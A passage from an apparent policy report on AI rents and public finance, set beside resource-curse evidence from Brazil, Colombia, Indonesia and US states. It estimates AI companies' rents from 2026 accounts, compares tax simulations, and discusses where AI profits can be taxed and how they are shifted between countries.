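Neither explanation is fully reassuring about AI. In many rich countries, workers see income tax on every payslip, so replacing it with taxes on AI companies would be more noticeable than replacing a hidden tax. People may also feel less ownership of AI money than of oil money. Ghana's law treats the oil off its coast as national property, so Ghanaians can easily think of it as partly theirs. Americans may find it harder to feel that way about a software company's profits, unless a law gives the public a share.

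### Brazilian towns with extra money

Even in Kananga, Weigel measured people's reactions at most about 13 months after the tax campaign. Local governments in Brazil have received windfalls for years, so researchers can see what politicians do with them.

The Brazilian federal government gives towns money according to their population, and the amount jumps at certain thresholds. Towns just above a threshold get noticeably more than towns just below it, though they should otherwise be much alike. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) compared these towns in *The Political Resource Curse* to separate the effect of the money from the effects of being a bigger or richer place. They found that larger transfers increased observed corruption and attracted less educated candidates for mayor. Incumbents also became more likely to win re-election, according to Todesco's *More Transfers, More Corruption*,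 a summary from the researchers' university.

Voters may re-elect mayors who steal more because they can see a new clinic more easily than they can see the budget. Suppose a mayor has a budget of 100, spends 90 on services and steals 10. If the budget rises to 120, the mayor can spend 95 on services and steal 25. Voters who don't know the budget grew will see only that services have improved.

Brazil pays offshore oil royalties to coastal towns under a fixed geographic rule, so a mayor can't bring in more of this money by governing well. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, found that oil-rich towns reported spending much more on public services, but surveys and administrative records showed much smaller improvements in services and household incomes, if any. An earlier version, Caselli and Michaels (2009), used media and police records and found more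 alleged illegal activity involving mayors where oil output was very large. The gap between reported spending and results doesn't prove theft, since a town can also waste money legally.

Monteiro and Ferraz (2010), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, studied oil royalties in Brazilian towns and found that incumbents had a large advantage in the 2000 election, after the boom, but not in later ones. Mayors had hired more public employees, and voters who knew little about the royalties apparently took this as a sign of competence. As voters learned about the money, they stopped giving mayors credit for it. By 2008, mayors in towns with local media were having more trouble getting re-elected.

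The hiring looks less like the patronage in Robinson and colleagues' model, where each new employee has a personal reason to keep the incumbent in office. In *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, Monteiro and Ferraz argue that the timing of the hiring doesn't fit vote-buying, and they reject the idea that oil makes leaders unaccountable.

If AI revenue grew quickly, the first government to receive it might get the same undeserved credit. A national press would probably report where the money came from sooner than the newspapers of a Brazilian coastal town did. But a government that wins even one election on that credit can do lasting damage if it uses the next term to weaken the courts or change the electoral rules, which a Brazilian mayor has no power to do.

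### Taxes and royalties in the same budget

Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared the effects of oil royalties and local tax revenue in Colombia. The Brazilian studies show what happens when a town gets more money, but they don't make this comparison. When Colombian officials update the property register, homes that have risen in value owe more tax, so the town's revenue rises for reasons that have little to do with how well the mayor governs. Martínez found that this extra tax revenue improved local education, health and water services more than an equal increase in oil royalties did, even though the law reserved royalties for those services.

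Martínez suggests that voters may be uninformed about money that doesn't come out of their own pockets, or uninterested in it. Another possible explanation is that oil prices fluctuate, so a careful mayor might hesitate to hire teachers with money that could be gone in two years, whereas property tax comes in every year. If volatility is the main reason, a government with steady AI income might spend it as well as tax revenue, but steadiness won't help if the main reason is voters' inattention.

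*Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform gave some of them resource money. Those districts spent more but didn't lower local taxes, contrary to what the rentier effect predicts. However, Indonesian districts have little control over taxes, so this is weak evidence about what a national government that could abolish its income tax would do.

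### American states

Private companies produce most of the oil in the United States, and state governments tax it, much as they might tax AI. The country is also a rich, long-established democracy, the kind for which cross-country evidence of a resource curse is weakest. In *Lessons from Strange Cases*, Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe (2008) used more than seventy years of data and found that states more dependent on natural resources had slower growth and less competitive politics. This suggests that the resource curse is not limited to dictatorships.

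Louisiana is one of the states they examined in detail. Huey Long became governor in 1928 and raised taxes on oil and other extracted resources to pay for free schoolbooks, which were popular and useful. He also built a political machine that collected contributions from state employees. By the time he was assassinated in 1935, he dominated the state's government even though he had moved to the US Senate. He did all this without nationalizing an oil company. But Louisiana was also poor, and earlier governments had neglected much of its population, so Long might have become powerful even with less oil money.

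*Deep Determinants of Corruption?* argues that resource extraction makes corruption worse in US states that already have a lot of it but doesn't create it in cleaner ones. The paper uses federal corruption convictions in all fifty states from 1976 to 2012. Federal prosecutors bring these cases, so a state's own officials can't easily hide corruption by declining to investigate it.

Alaska is a test of whether people ignore windfalls, because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half. In 2018 he abandoned a struggling re-election campaign, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore full payments. Alaskans were clearly paying attention to the dividend. In 2019 Dunleavy tried to cut the state university's funding by about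 40 percent, but partially retreated after an outcry. A dividend gives voters a strong reason to defend it, but they may also have to defend other public spending from cuts made to pay for it.

### What carries over to AI revenue

The effects of the money are much easier to identify in these studies than in national statistics. Two Brazilian towns on either side of a population threshold share a constitution, a currency and a federal police force, so these cannot explain differences between them. In Blora and Kananga, who faced a tax was decided at random.

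But the same features limit what the studies can show about national governments. A corrupt mayor in Brazil still faces federal auditors and elections run by someone else. Huey Long never controlled the US Army or the Supreme Court. If windfalls make local politicians behave worse even under these constraints, a national leader who could use the money to weaken such constraints might do more harm. On the other hand, a president usually faces closer scrutiny from journalists and rivals than a small-town mayor does, so local studies could also exaggerate the effect.

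The people in these experiments also still worked. In Blora, 93 percent of households had paid at least one tax in the previous year, and the windfall group kept paying those taxes after the canvasser left. The experiment briefly changed what people believed about the budget, but not how much the government needed them. People in Blora also didn't have to worry about losing their income if they sent a critical postcard. A family living entirely on state payments might be just as interested in the budget but more afraid to complain about it.

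The findings about information probably carry over best to AI revenue. In Blora, people cared about misspent windfalls once they knew about them, and Brazilian voters became harder to fool as they learned about the royalties. A government with AI income could publish how much it collects from each company and how it spends the money. Disclosure should be easier for a tax that a legislature has debated than for revenue that a president negotiates privately, like the American government's share of chip sales to China.

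Kananga is a less hopeful precedent. Residents there got officials to listen because the officials wanted taxes that most residents were still refusing to pay. People with no taxable income wouldn't have this leverage, even with better information. They would have to rely on their votes, and none of these studies tests how well votes work when a government needs nothing else from voters.

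## Accounts and simulations of the size of AI rents

A windfall far too small to replace taxes can still change how a mayor behaves. A national government would need far more money to stop depending on its taxpayers, and the oil states are the best guide to how much more.

### Oil as the yardstick

The World Bank estimates oil rents from the price of oil, the average cost of producing it and the quantity a country extracts (Our World in Data, 2025). Its *Total natural resources rents (% of GDP)* series ends in 2021, and the pandemic distorted the last two years, so 2019 is a better year to use.

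In 2019, oil rents were 42.1 percent of GDP in Kuwait, 39.6 percent in Iraq and 24.2 percent in Saudi Arabia, according to IndexMundi's *Oil rents (% of GDP)*, which republishes World Bank estimates. Norway's were 4.5 percent, according to *Norway*, a page of similar data for that country.

Oil's share of public revenue is higher than its share of GDP. Oil usually supplies around nine-tenths of public revenue in Kuwait and Iraq, and Drago and Laine put the share at 75 percent for Saudi Arabia and 30 percent for Norway. The figure of 4.5 percent of GDP for Norway's rents leaves out natural gas, which Norway exports in large amounts and which became extremely expensive in 2022. This omission can make the two Norwegian figures look inconsistent, since public revenue there is more than half of GDP and rents of 4.5 percent of GDP could supply less than a tenth of it.

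Three numbers determine how much a government depends on rents: rents as a share of GDP (s), the fraction of those rents that the government collects (c), and total public revenue as a share of GDP (g). The share of public revenue that comes from rents is then

s × c / g

Saudi public revenue was roughly 30 percent of GDP in 2019. If the government had collected all the oil rent, oil would have supplied 24.2/30, or about 80 percent, of its revenue, which is close to Drago and Laine's figure.

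American federal revenue is about a sixth of GDP. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, and ignoring what shareholders pay on their dividends, AI rents would have to reach about 40 percent of GDP to supply half of that revenue, which is nearly the level of Kuwait's oil rents. If the federal government instead collected 98 percent of the rents, as oil governments did after the nationalizations of the 1970s, rents of 8.5 percent of GDP would be enough. A government that owned the AI companies could therefore become a rentier state with less than a quarter of the rents it would need if it taxed them at today's rate.

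### What AI companies earned in 2026

Most of the profit from AI so far has gone to the companies that sell the hardware. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the three months to October 25, 2026, 93 percent of it from data centres. The two best-known independent AI developers were much smaller and lost money.

| Latest quarter, billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
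| Nvidia | 115.8 | +77.5 |
| Anthropic | 17 | −0.5 |
| OpenAI | 10 | −13.5 |

The Anthropic figures come from the company's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), which relies on newspaper reports; OpenAI does not yet publish its accounts. The company also made a loss in 2025, when it spent 34 billion dollars against revenue of 13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

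Anthropic reported three measures of profit for the first half of 2026: a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars, an operating loss of 693 million and an adjusted operating profit of 1.6 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains the differences. Most of the net loss came from notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes rose in value because investors thought more highly of the company, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss of 72.4 billion. The operating loss excludes that charge, and the adjusted figure also excludes employees' share-based pay and non-cash donations to charity.

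None of these figures measures rent. Some of what a developer spends in a year goes into models that will earn money later, so its operating result can understate what the business is worth. But operating profit also includes the normal return that investors require, which is not rent. Revenue can be far from both operating profit and rent. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in 11.6 billion dollars in the second quarter and spent 5.6 billion on computing. After salaries and other costs, operating income was 974 million, much less than the 6 billion a government might expect to tax if it saw only revenue and computing costs.

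The cloud companies are harder to include because they don't report AI separately in their accounts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers for AI as well as for other uses, such as payroll systems and video streaming. Amazon's cloud division made around 40 billion dollars of operating profit in 2024 on sales of about 108 billion, but it had been very profitable for years before the AI boom.

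### A rough estimate of the rent

Nvidia's accounts are clear enough for a rough calculation. We treat its latest quarter as typical of a whole year and use round numbers for the other inputs: $300 billion for the capital it uses, 10 percent for a normal return on that capital, $33 trillion for annual American GDP, and $5.5 trillion for annual federal revenue.

| Step | Billions of dollars a year |
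|---|---|
| Nvidia's operating profit (4 × 77.5) | 310 |
| Normal return (10% of 300) | −30 |
| Nvidia's rent | 280 |
| Operating losses at OpenAI and Anthropic (4 × 14) | −56 |
| Nvidia's rent after those losses | 224 |

The losses are subtracted because AI developers are among the main users of Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI pays for much of its computing with investors' money. Some of Nvidia's profit therefore comes from investors who hope AI will make money rather than from customers who have found AI worth paying for. If the developers' losses turn out to be good investments, 280 billion is the better figure.

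Either way, the result is between 0.7 and 0.8 percent of GDP. Norway's oil rents were more than five times as large a share of GDP, and Kuwait's about fifty times. If Nvidia paid the full 21 percent corporate tax on its operating profit, the federal government would receive 65 billion dollars, or 1.2 percent of its revenue.

The estimate omits several companies that probably earn rents, including the manufacturers of Nvidia's chips, the makers of the memory used with them, and Google, which designs its own chips. Doubling the 280 billion to allow for these companies would give 1.7 percent of GDP, still well below Norway's share. The estimate may also be too high, because part of the 280 billion rewards years of risky research. Nvidia's accounts may also change, since *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (AiSeek, 2026), a summary on a news aggregator, mentions an accounting investigation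 by the American financial regulator.

Share prices give another way to guess at future profits. Dina reports that Anthropic was worth 1.4 trillion dollars in early December and that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a value of 1.25 trillion. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year and profits stay level, the two companies, which currently lose money, would together have to earn 265 billion dollars a year to justify those values. That is only 0.8 percent of GDP, so investors either don't expect rents on the scale of Kuwait's or doubt that shareholders would be allowed to keep them.

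### How competition shrinks the rent

Anthropic's customers can also choose models from OpenAI and Google. Deutscher notes that Google's newest model outperformed one of Anthropic's on several benchmarks within days of the prospectus. To keep customers, each developer has to train better models, cut prices, or both.

Open-weight models add to the pressure because customers can use them without paying the developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

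A developer's rent depends on how long its lead lasts. If a model cost 3 billion dollars to train and earned 1 billion a month above its running costs until a free model caught up, a three-month lead would only recover the training cost, while a six-month lead would yield 3 billion in rent. A developer that kept training new models, each with a three-month lead, could therefore earn 12 billion dollars a year above running costs and still have no rent for a government to tax.

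Actual customers don't leave that quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, despite competition from open models. A business that has built its software around one model has to retest that software before switching, and for difficult work a slightly better model can be worth a much higher price. A three-month lead on a benchmark may also understate the lead in the tasks customers care about. But the same competitive pressure exists at every level of quality. Once a free model is good enough for bookkeeping, a bookkeeping firm has little reason to pay extra for a model that can also do research in physics.

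Constant reinvestment has a similar effect on tax revenue, even when a company is profitable. A company that spends its profits on chips can deduct their cost, often quickly, so its taxable profit may stay small as long as it keeps expanding. A government could wait years for AI companies to stop growing and pay much tax, and by then competitors may have taken the rent.

### Why chips look more like oil than models do

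Even a free model needs hardware to run on, so competition between models can move rent to hardware suppliers instead of eliminating it. In the third quarter, Anthropic took a $5 billion charge because demand had exceeded its forecasts and it had to buy computing hardware at a premium. Deutscher explains that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. At least part of the $5 billion was scarcity rent, which the supplier collected.

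Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. An oil producer with that margin would have a very good field. But other companies can design chips and build factories to make them, whereas they can't create oil reserves like Kuwait's. Google already supplies its own chips to Anthropic under an agreement with the chip designer Broadcom. New factories take years to build, so Nvidia's rents could last for some time, but its high margins give customers a strong reason to find another supplier.

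The cost of computing also protects developers that are already large. On September 30 Anthropic had 895.4 billion dollars of outstanding commitments for infrastructure. Tully examined an earlier total of 630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 441 billion of it, or 70 percent. A new competitor would struggle to raise that much. But Anthropic has to pay whether or not it has the customers, so these commitments could turn its profits into losses if prices fall.

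Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect scale to favour a few companies. Training a leading model is very expensive, but the developer can then run copies on as much hardware as is available. A company with many customers spreads the training cost over all of them and can undercut a smaller one. This may lead to a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Growiec and colleagues also suspect that AI companies are charging low prices now to grow quickly. If so, current losses are a poor guide to future rents. Uber and Amazon lost money for years before they became profitable.

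Their economic model gives a reason to expect hardware to keep the larger share in the long run. In the model, production needs both physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply, and neither input can replace the other. As long as AI is only a tool that people use, its share of income falls toward zero as it becomes abundant, because human thinking remains scarce. If AI can do every essential task alone, all thinking becomes abundant, physical capital becomes the scarce input, and its owners' share of income rises toward 100 percent.

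But most of that income might not be rent. If companies can build as many robots and computers as they like, competition should push the owners' earnings down to a normal return. A government that lived on taxes on those earnings would be as independent of its citizens' work as an oil monarchy, but it would still depend on investors, who would stop building data centres if it took 98 percent.

### How long the rents last

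Oil rents fluctuate a lot. Norway's fell to 2.7 percent of GDP in 2016 and were back at 5.2 percent two years later. But the oil is still there when the price recovers, and a government that has saved some money can wait. Kuwait has enough oil reserves to keep producing at its present rate for many decades.

A company that loses its lead in AI has no such reserve. Its old models lose value as better ones appear, and its chips become outdated within several years. Nvidia's profits have so far exceeded expectations, with operating profit rising by 115 percent in a year, but they could probably also fall by half in the same amount of time.

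This complicates Drago and Laine's point that AI does not run out. A country with several strong companies could keep collecting rent as they replaced one another, but a country that depended on one or two would face a risk more like relying on sales of a single popular phone. Finland had roughly that experience with Nokia, but it had plenty of other taxpayers to fall back on, and a fully automated economy would not.

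### When automation makes a government poorer

The upper limit on AI rents is the value of the work that AI replaces. Kulveit and colleagues put American workers' share of GDP at about 60 percent. If AI did all their work at almost no cost, and a monopolist could charge what the workers used to earn, its profit would be larger relative to the economy than Kuwait's oil rents. If many companies sold the same AI at cost, there would be almost no rent. The rents from the same technology could therefore vary widely, depending on how sellers set their prices.

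In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, written for the research organisation RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) simulated a hypothetical economy in which AI has displaced all human labour and a transitional one in which it has displaced 10 percent of the workforce. In each, they varied whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost.

They start from the fact that 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. They describe both as taxes on labour income, which is a little too strong, because individuals also pay income tax on dividends, pensions and gains from selling shares. But most of the money depends on wages, and high earners pay a disproportionate share of it, so AI that replaced lawyers and programmers would cost the government more than AI that replaced the same number of cleaners.

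Under monopoly pricing, most of the displaced workers' pay becomes profit. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to raise as much from that profit as the government now raises from wages. For example, if a job pays 100 and income and payroll taxes take 40 of it, corporate tax would have to take 40 from the resulting profit to replace that revenue.

| What happens to the job | AI company's profit | Federal tax on wages or AI profit |
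|---|---|---|
| A person does it for 100 | 0 | 40 |
| A monopolist charges 100 for AI that costs almost nothing to run | 100 | 21 |
| Competitors sell the AI at cost | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, a tax rate of 40 percent, about double the present one, would restore the lost revenue. In the third, no corporate tax rate would help, because there is no profit to tax. Customers gain from lower prices, but the government has no tax that automatically captures that gain.

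Price and Suresh warn that cheap AI could also undercut companies that have nothing to do with AI and lower their profits. If prices fell across the economy, tax receipts in dollars could fall even while people could buy as much as before, but government debts would not. In the worst case, displaced workers find no new jobs and spend less, which reduces the sales of the companies that were supposed to pay the extra tax. Even if the workers find similar jobs, the disruption in the meantime would cost the government about as much as a recession.

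Price and Suresh recommend planning income support and relying less on wage taxes. They also list special taxes and nationalization among the options if a few AI companies make enormous profits. That makes sense for the budget, but it would bring the United States politically closer to the oil states of the 1970s.

The poor government in the third case faces a different problem from Kuwait's. It doesn't have the money to buy off its citizens or build up a large police force. But it would gain no more revenue by investing in its citizens than a rich government would, and it would be in a weak position to bargain with whoever did have money.

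### Simulations in which revenue rises

Other researchers are less worried, at least for the next few years. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) that rapid AI growth could add as much as 216 billion dollars to yearly federal revenue by 2030, though the gain may be smaller if growth goes mostly to owners of capital. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, published by World Commerce Review, adds that greater inequality would itself raise revenue under present law, but would also create demands for redistribution, which would cost money.

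The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes new taxes on technology, makes the strongest claim. ITIF (2026) argues that governments shouldn't redesign their taxes in advance. Because the economy keeps growing, it says, labour's share of income would have to fall sharply before tax revenue fell at all.

An invented example shows why growth matters for tax revenue. Suppose GDP is 100, with 60 going to labour and 40 to capital, and the government taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. It collects 18 from labour and 6 from capital, or 24 in total. If AI raises GDP to 120, revenue stays above 24 until labour's income falls to 40, which is a third of GDP. Without growth, revenue would start falling as soon as labour's share did.

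ITIF has a good point about the budget, but the rentier effect depends on where the money comes from. In the example, when labour's share has fallen to a third, the government still collects 24, but 12 now comes from labour and 12 from capital. Workers supply half of its revenue, down from three-quarters. Because total revenue is unchanged, there would be no budget crisis to prompt a debate, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, citizens would have lost a good part of their influence over the state.

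The Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* gives estimates between those of ITIF and those of Price and Suresh. It simulates six scenarios for an average rich country over ten years. Total tax revenue is about flat in the most favourable scenario and 15 percent lower in the least favourable. With modest support for displaced workers, the government could be as much as 28 percent worse off. The studies' results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about growth, new jobs and prices, and so far there is little data to show which assumptions are right.

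### Which taxes would still work

If wages stop being a good source of revenue, a government has to find another one. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what it should tax in each of two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work, but people are still the consumers. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of the economy's resources for their own purposes.

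The problem with wage taxes is easy to see in a formula from their work that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce. The most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5 and capital's share at 40 percent, the limit is 46 percent of GDP, far more than any government needs from wages. If capital's share rises to 80 percent, the limit drops to 18 percent, slightly more than the federal government collects today from all sources. To reach even that, it would have to take about 91 percent of everyone's wages. At a capital share of 95 percent, the limit is below 5 percent of GDP.

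For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing consumption. A tax on spending reaches people whether their money comes from wages, shares or land, and unlike a tax on the normal return to capital, it doesn't discourage saving. In the example of the automated job, it would also recover some of what customers saved when AI became cheap, once they spent that money on something else. Many countries already have a value-added tax that could do this, though the United States does not.

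Taxes on AI services fit this stage if they apply only to final consumers. One version is a token tax, a surcharge on the small units of text that AI companies bill for. A family that asks an AI model to plan its holiday would pay the tax, but a factory that uses the same model to schedule deliveries would not, because taxing the factory would make production less efficient. For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave taxes on computers and robots for the second stage.

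Rents are good to tax in both stages because production doesn't depend on them, so even a rate close to 100 percent shouldn't reduce it. Korinek and Lockwood apply this explicitly to monopoly rents and to companies that produce computing hardware. In practice, a tax office might mistake the reward for Nvidia's research for rent, and taxing it away could prevent the next such company from being created. If the government cannot tell rent and normal returns apart, the best single rate on both is higher than it would be for normal returns alone, because part of the revenue comes from rents, which can be taxed without reducing production.

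In the second stage of Korinek and Lockwood's model, an AI entity owns all the capital and consumes nothing the government can tax, so people live entirely on what the government takes from it. Taking more now leaves less capital later, much like harvesting timber from a growing forest. Under simple assumptions, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent.

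This is 4 percent of the capital, including the year's growth, not of profit. If capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year, the government takes 4.8 for people to live on and leaves 115.2. The following year, the remaining capital grows to 138.2 and people receive 5.5. The best rate depends on how willing people are to trade consumption now for more later. In another version, where they are less willing, it is about 11 percent, and they would receive 13.2 in the first year.

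This second stage describes a pure rentier state, in which the public depends on the government for all its consumption and contributes nothing to its revenue. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the planner wants to make people as well off as possible and that the AI entity obeys the planner's tax demands. Those assumptions are reasonable for finding the best tax rate, but they leave out the question Mahdavy and Beblawi raised about oil, which is why a government that doesn't need revenue from its public would care about the public's welfare.

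Even in the first stage, when the state taxes consumption, citizens may gain little leverage from the tax. Such a state is not a rentier state by the usual definition, because it taxes its citizens. But if most of their spending comes out of a monthly government payment, the tax only takes back part of what the government handed out, and paying it gives them no leverage. They would have more if they owned shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood suggest "universal basic capital", which would give everyone such a stake, as one way to prepare.

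### When AI rents might become large

Nvidia's operating profit more than doubled over the past year, while the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If Nvidia's rent of 280 billion dollars kept doubling every year and American GDP stayed at 33 trillion dollars, the rent would exceed Norway's oil rents as a share of GDP in about two and a half years and Kuwait's in under six.

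The first part of that calculation is conceivable. The second would require Nvidia, at its present margins, to sell about $23 trillion of products a year, equal to 70 percent of American GDP. Customers worldwide could afford this only if AI were already doing a large part of the world's work. Rents on a Kuwaiti scale are therefore unlikely to arrive long before broad automation, so forecasts of automation roughly indicate the earliest date for them.

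Those forecasts differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asking when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good prediction record, answered 2047. Since the question left out physical work, their dates for full automation would presumably be later.

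*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is at the other extreme. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and by the end of that year the automated research has produced systems better than people at nearly every mental task. Anthropic's prospectus gives no such date, but Deutscher reports that the company believes its models will soon be able to "dramatically" speed up AI development.

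The disagreement is partly about which milestone counts. The panel's milestone requires AI to outperform top professionals in every office job, and AI could do most of a programmer's work years before that. Government revenue would also be affected much earlier, because the trouble that Price and Suresh simulated occurs once AI affects a tenth of the workforce. The budget could therefore suffer an early shock even if the panel's milestone comes late.

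It also matters whether the rents arrive before the wages disappear. If they do, a government can replace wage taxes with income from the rents and might hardly notice the change. If wage taxes collapse first, it will need money quickly, and AI companies will be in a strong position to negotiate the terms. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to prepare, for example by having a public fund buy shares in AI companies. A tenth of Anthropic would cost 140 billion dollars at its December value, or about a week of federal spending. The same stake would cost much more once investors were sure of the rents.

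## Data on where AI rents arise and who can tax them

Any government with enough money can buy shares in an AI company once they are on sale, but most governments can't tax the company's profits. Whether a government can tax them depends on where the company is based, where its machines are and where it chooses to record its earnings.

### Country shares of oil and AI

The oil figures in this table come from the Energy Institute's yearly statistical review. The computing figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, in which the research group Epoch AI uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have ended up. The chip-making share is a commonly cited estimate.

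| | Largest share | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Oil production, 2024 | United States, about 20% | Saudi Arabia and Russia, about 11% each |
| Proven oil reserves, 2020 | Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, about 17% each | Canada and Iran, 9–10% each |
| AI computing power installed since 2022 | United States, 72% | China, about 10% |
| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan, around 90% | South Korea and the United States |
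| Machines needed to print those chips | Netherlands, 100% | None |

AI is much more concentrated than oil at every stage. More than a dozen countries have depended largely on oil, but AI rents on that scale could arise in only a few places. Ownership is as concentrated as location. By the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Developers' revenue is also uneven, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

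Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects little change in shares of computing power by 2031. China would hold about 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent, leaving the United States with 69 percent.

But these shares could shift to better-run competitors, which can't happen with oil reserves such as Kuwait's. Japanese companies made about half of the world's chips by value in the late 1980s and only about a tenth thirty years later.

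### What can move

Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on specialized suppliers such as the German lens maker Zeiss. ASML and its supply network would be very hard to rebuild elsewhere, so the Netherlands can tax the company fairly safely. Even so, the possibility of leaving gives ASML bargaining power. When it suggested in 2024 that it might expand abroad because of planned limits on foreign workers and students, the Dutch government promised 2.5 billion euros for housing, transport and training around its headquarters. Dutch law also taxes profits from innovation at 9 percent instead of the normal 25.8 percent.

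Chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and stay where they are. Taiwan can therefore tax the existing factories of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, but it can't be sure that TSMC will build its next ones there. Under pressure from American tariffs, TSMC said in 2025 that it would raise its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion.

Most of today's AI rent goes to Nvidia, which designs chips but has other companies make them. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, puts its share of the specialized processors used to train AI models at about 92 percent. Designs and software aren't tied to a place, so a company can assign their legal ownership to a subsidiary almost anywhere. Even the United States, which has the strongest claim to AI rents, taxes much of the foreign profit from designs and software held at home at about 14 percent instead of 21,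 to give companies a reason to keep them there.

A data centre is closer to an oil well, because nobody can move the building or its power lines. But much of its cost is in chips that become outdated within several years. If the local government raises taxes sharply, the owner can keep the old chips running and install new ones in another country. Host governments often compete for data centres by giving up revenue. Virginia, for example, exempts data centre equipment from sales tax. Hosts do control electricity, land and water. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024 (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*), and regulators there now require new ones to provide their own generation or storage. In Chile, Google withdrew its design for a data centre after a court ordered a new assessment of the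 centre's effect on groundwater. A government that could charge for scarce electricity would collect some rent, though probably much less than the developers whose models run in the data centres would.

A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another continent in hours. Users are much less mobile, so Korinek and Lockwood's tax on consumption appeals to countries that have customers but no AI companies. A country can also tax a foreign company's local sales directly, as France has done with large digital companies since 2019. But this invites retaliation. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a similar tax just before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

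### Moving profits on paper

A company can move its profits to another country without moving anything else. Suppose an AI company earns a profit of 50 on subscriptions sold in France. Its French subsidiary pays an Irish subsidiary, which owns the rights to the model, a licence fee large enough to leave only 5 of the profit in France.

| | Profit recorded | Tax rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profit stays in France | 50 | 25% | 12.50 |
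| After the fee: France | 5 | 25% | 1.25 |
| After the fee: Ireland | 45 | 15% | 6.75 |

The company's total tax falls from 12.50 to 8, and France loses nine-tenths of its share. This practice, called profit shifting, is often legal, provided the fee resembles what two unrelated companies would have agreed. A tax inspector can look up the market price of a barrel of oil. But few unrelated companies have ever licensed a leading AI model on comparable terms, so the inspector has little to check the fee against.

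Governments lose an estimated 100 to 240 billion dollars a year to profit shifting, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Profits can also end up in a company's home country instead of a tax haven. Google pays more than 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue. Most other countries supply customers but collect very little tax, just as they would if the profits went to a haven.

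More than 140 countries had agreed on a two-part remedy through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. One part, Pillar One, would let countries tax very large companies according to where their customers are, but only on a quarter of the profit above 10 percent of sales. If a company has sales of 100 and a profit of 30, the profit above that threshold is 20, and a quarter of that is 5. If a tenth of its sales are in France, France could tax a tenth of the 5, or 0.5, and at a 25 percent rate it would collect 0.125. Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections.

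The other part, Pillar Two, is a minimum tax of 15 percent on companies with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros. If a haven taxes a subsidiary's profit at 5 percent, the parent company's home country can collect the remaining 10 percent, and other countries can if it doesn't, so the haven gains nothing by undercutting them. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from these top-ups because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax is somewhat lower, so the minimum is weakest for the companies that earn most of the AI rent.

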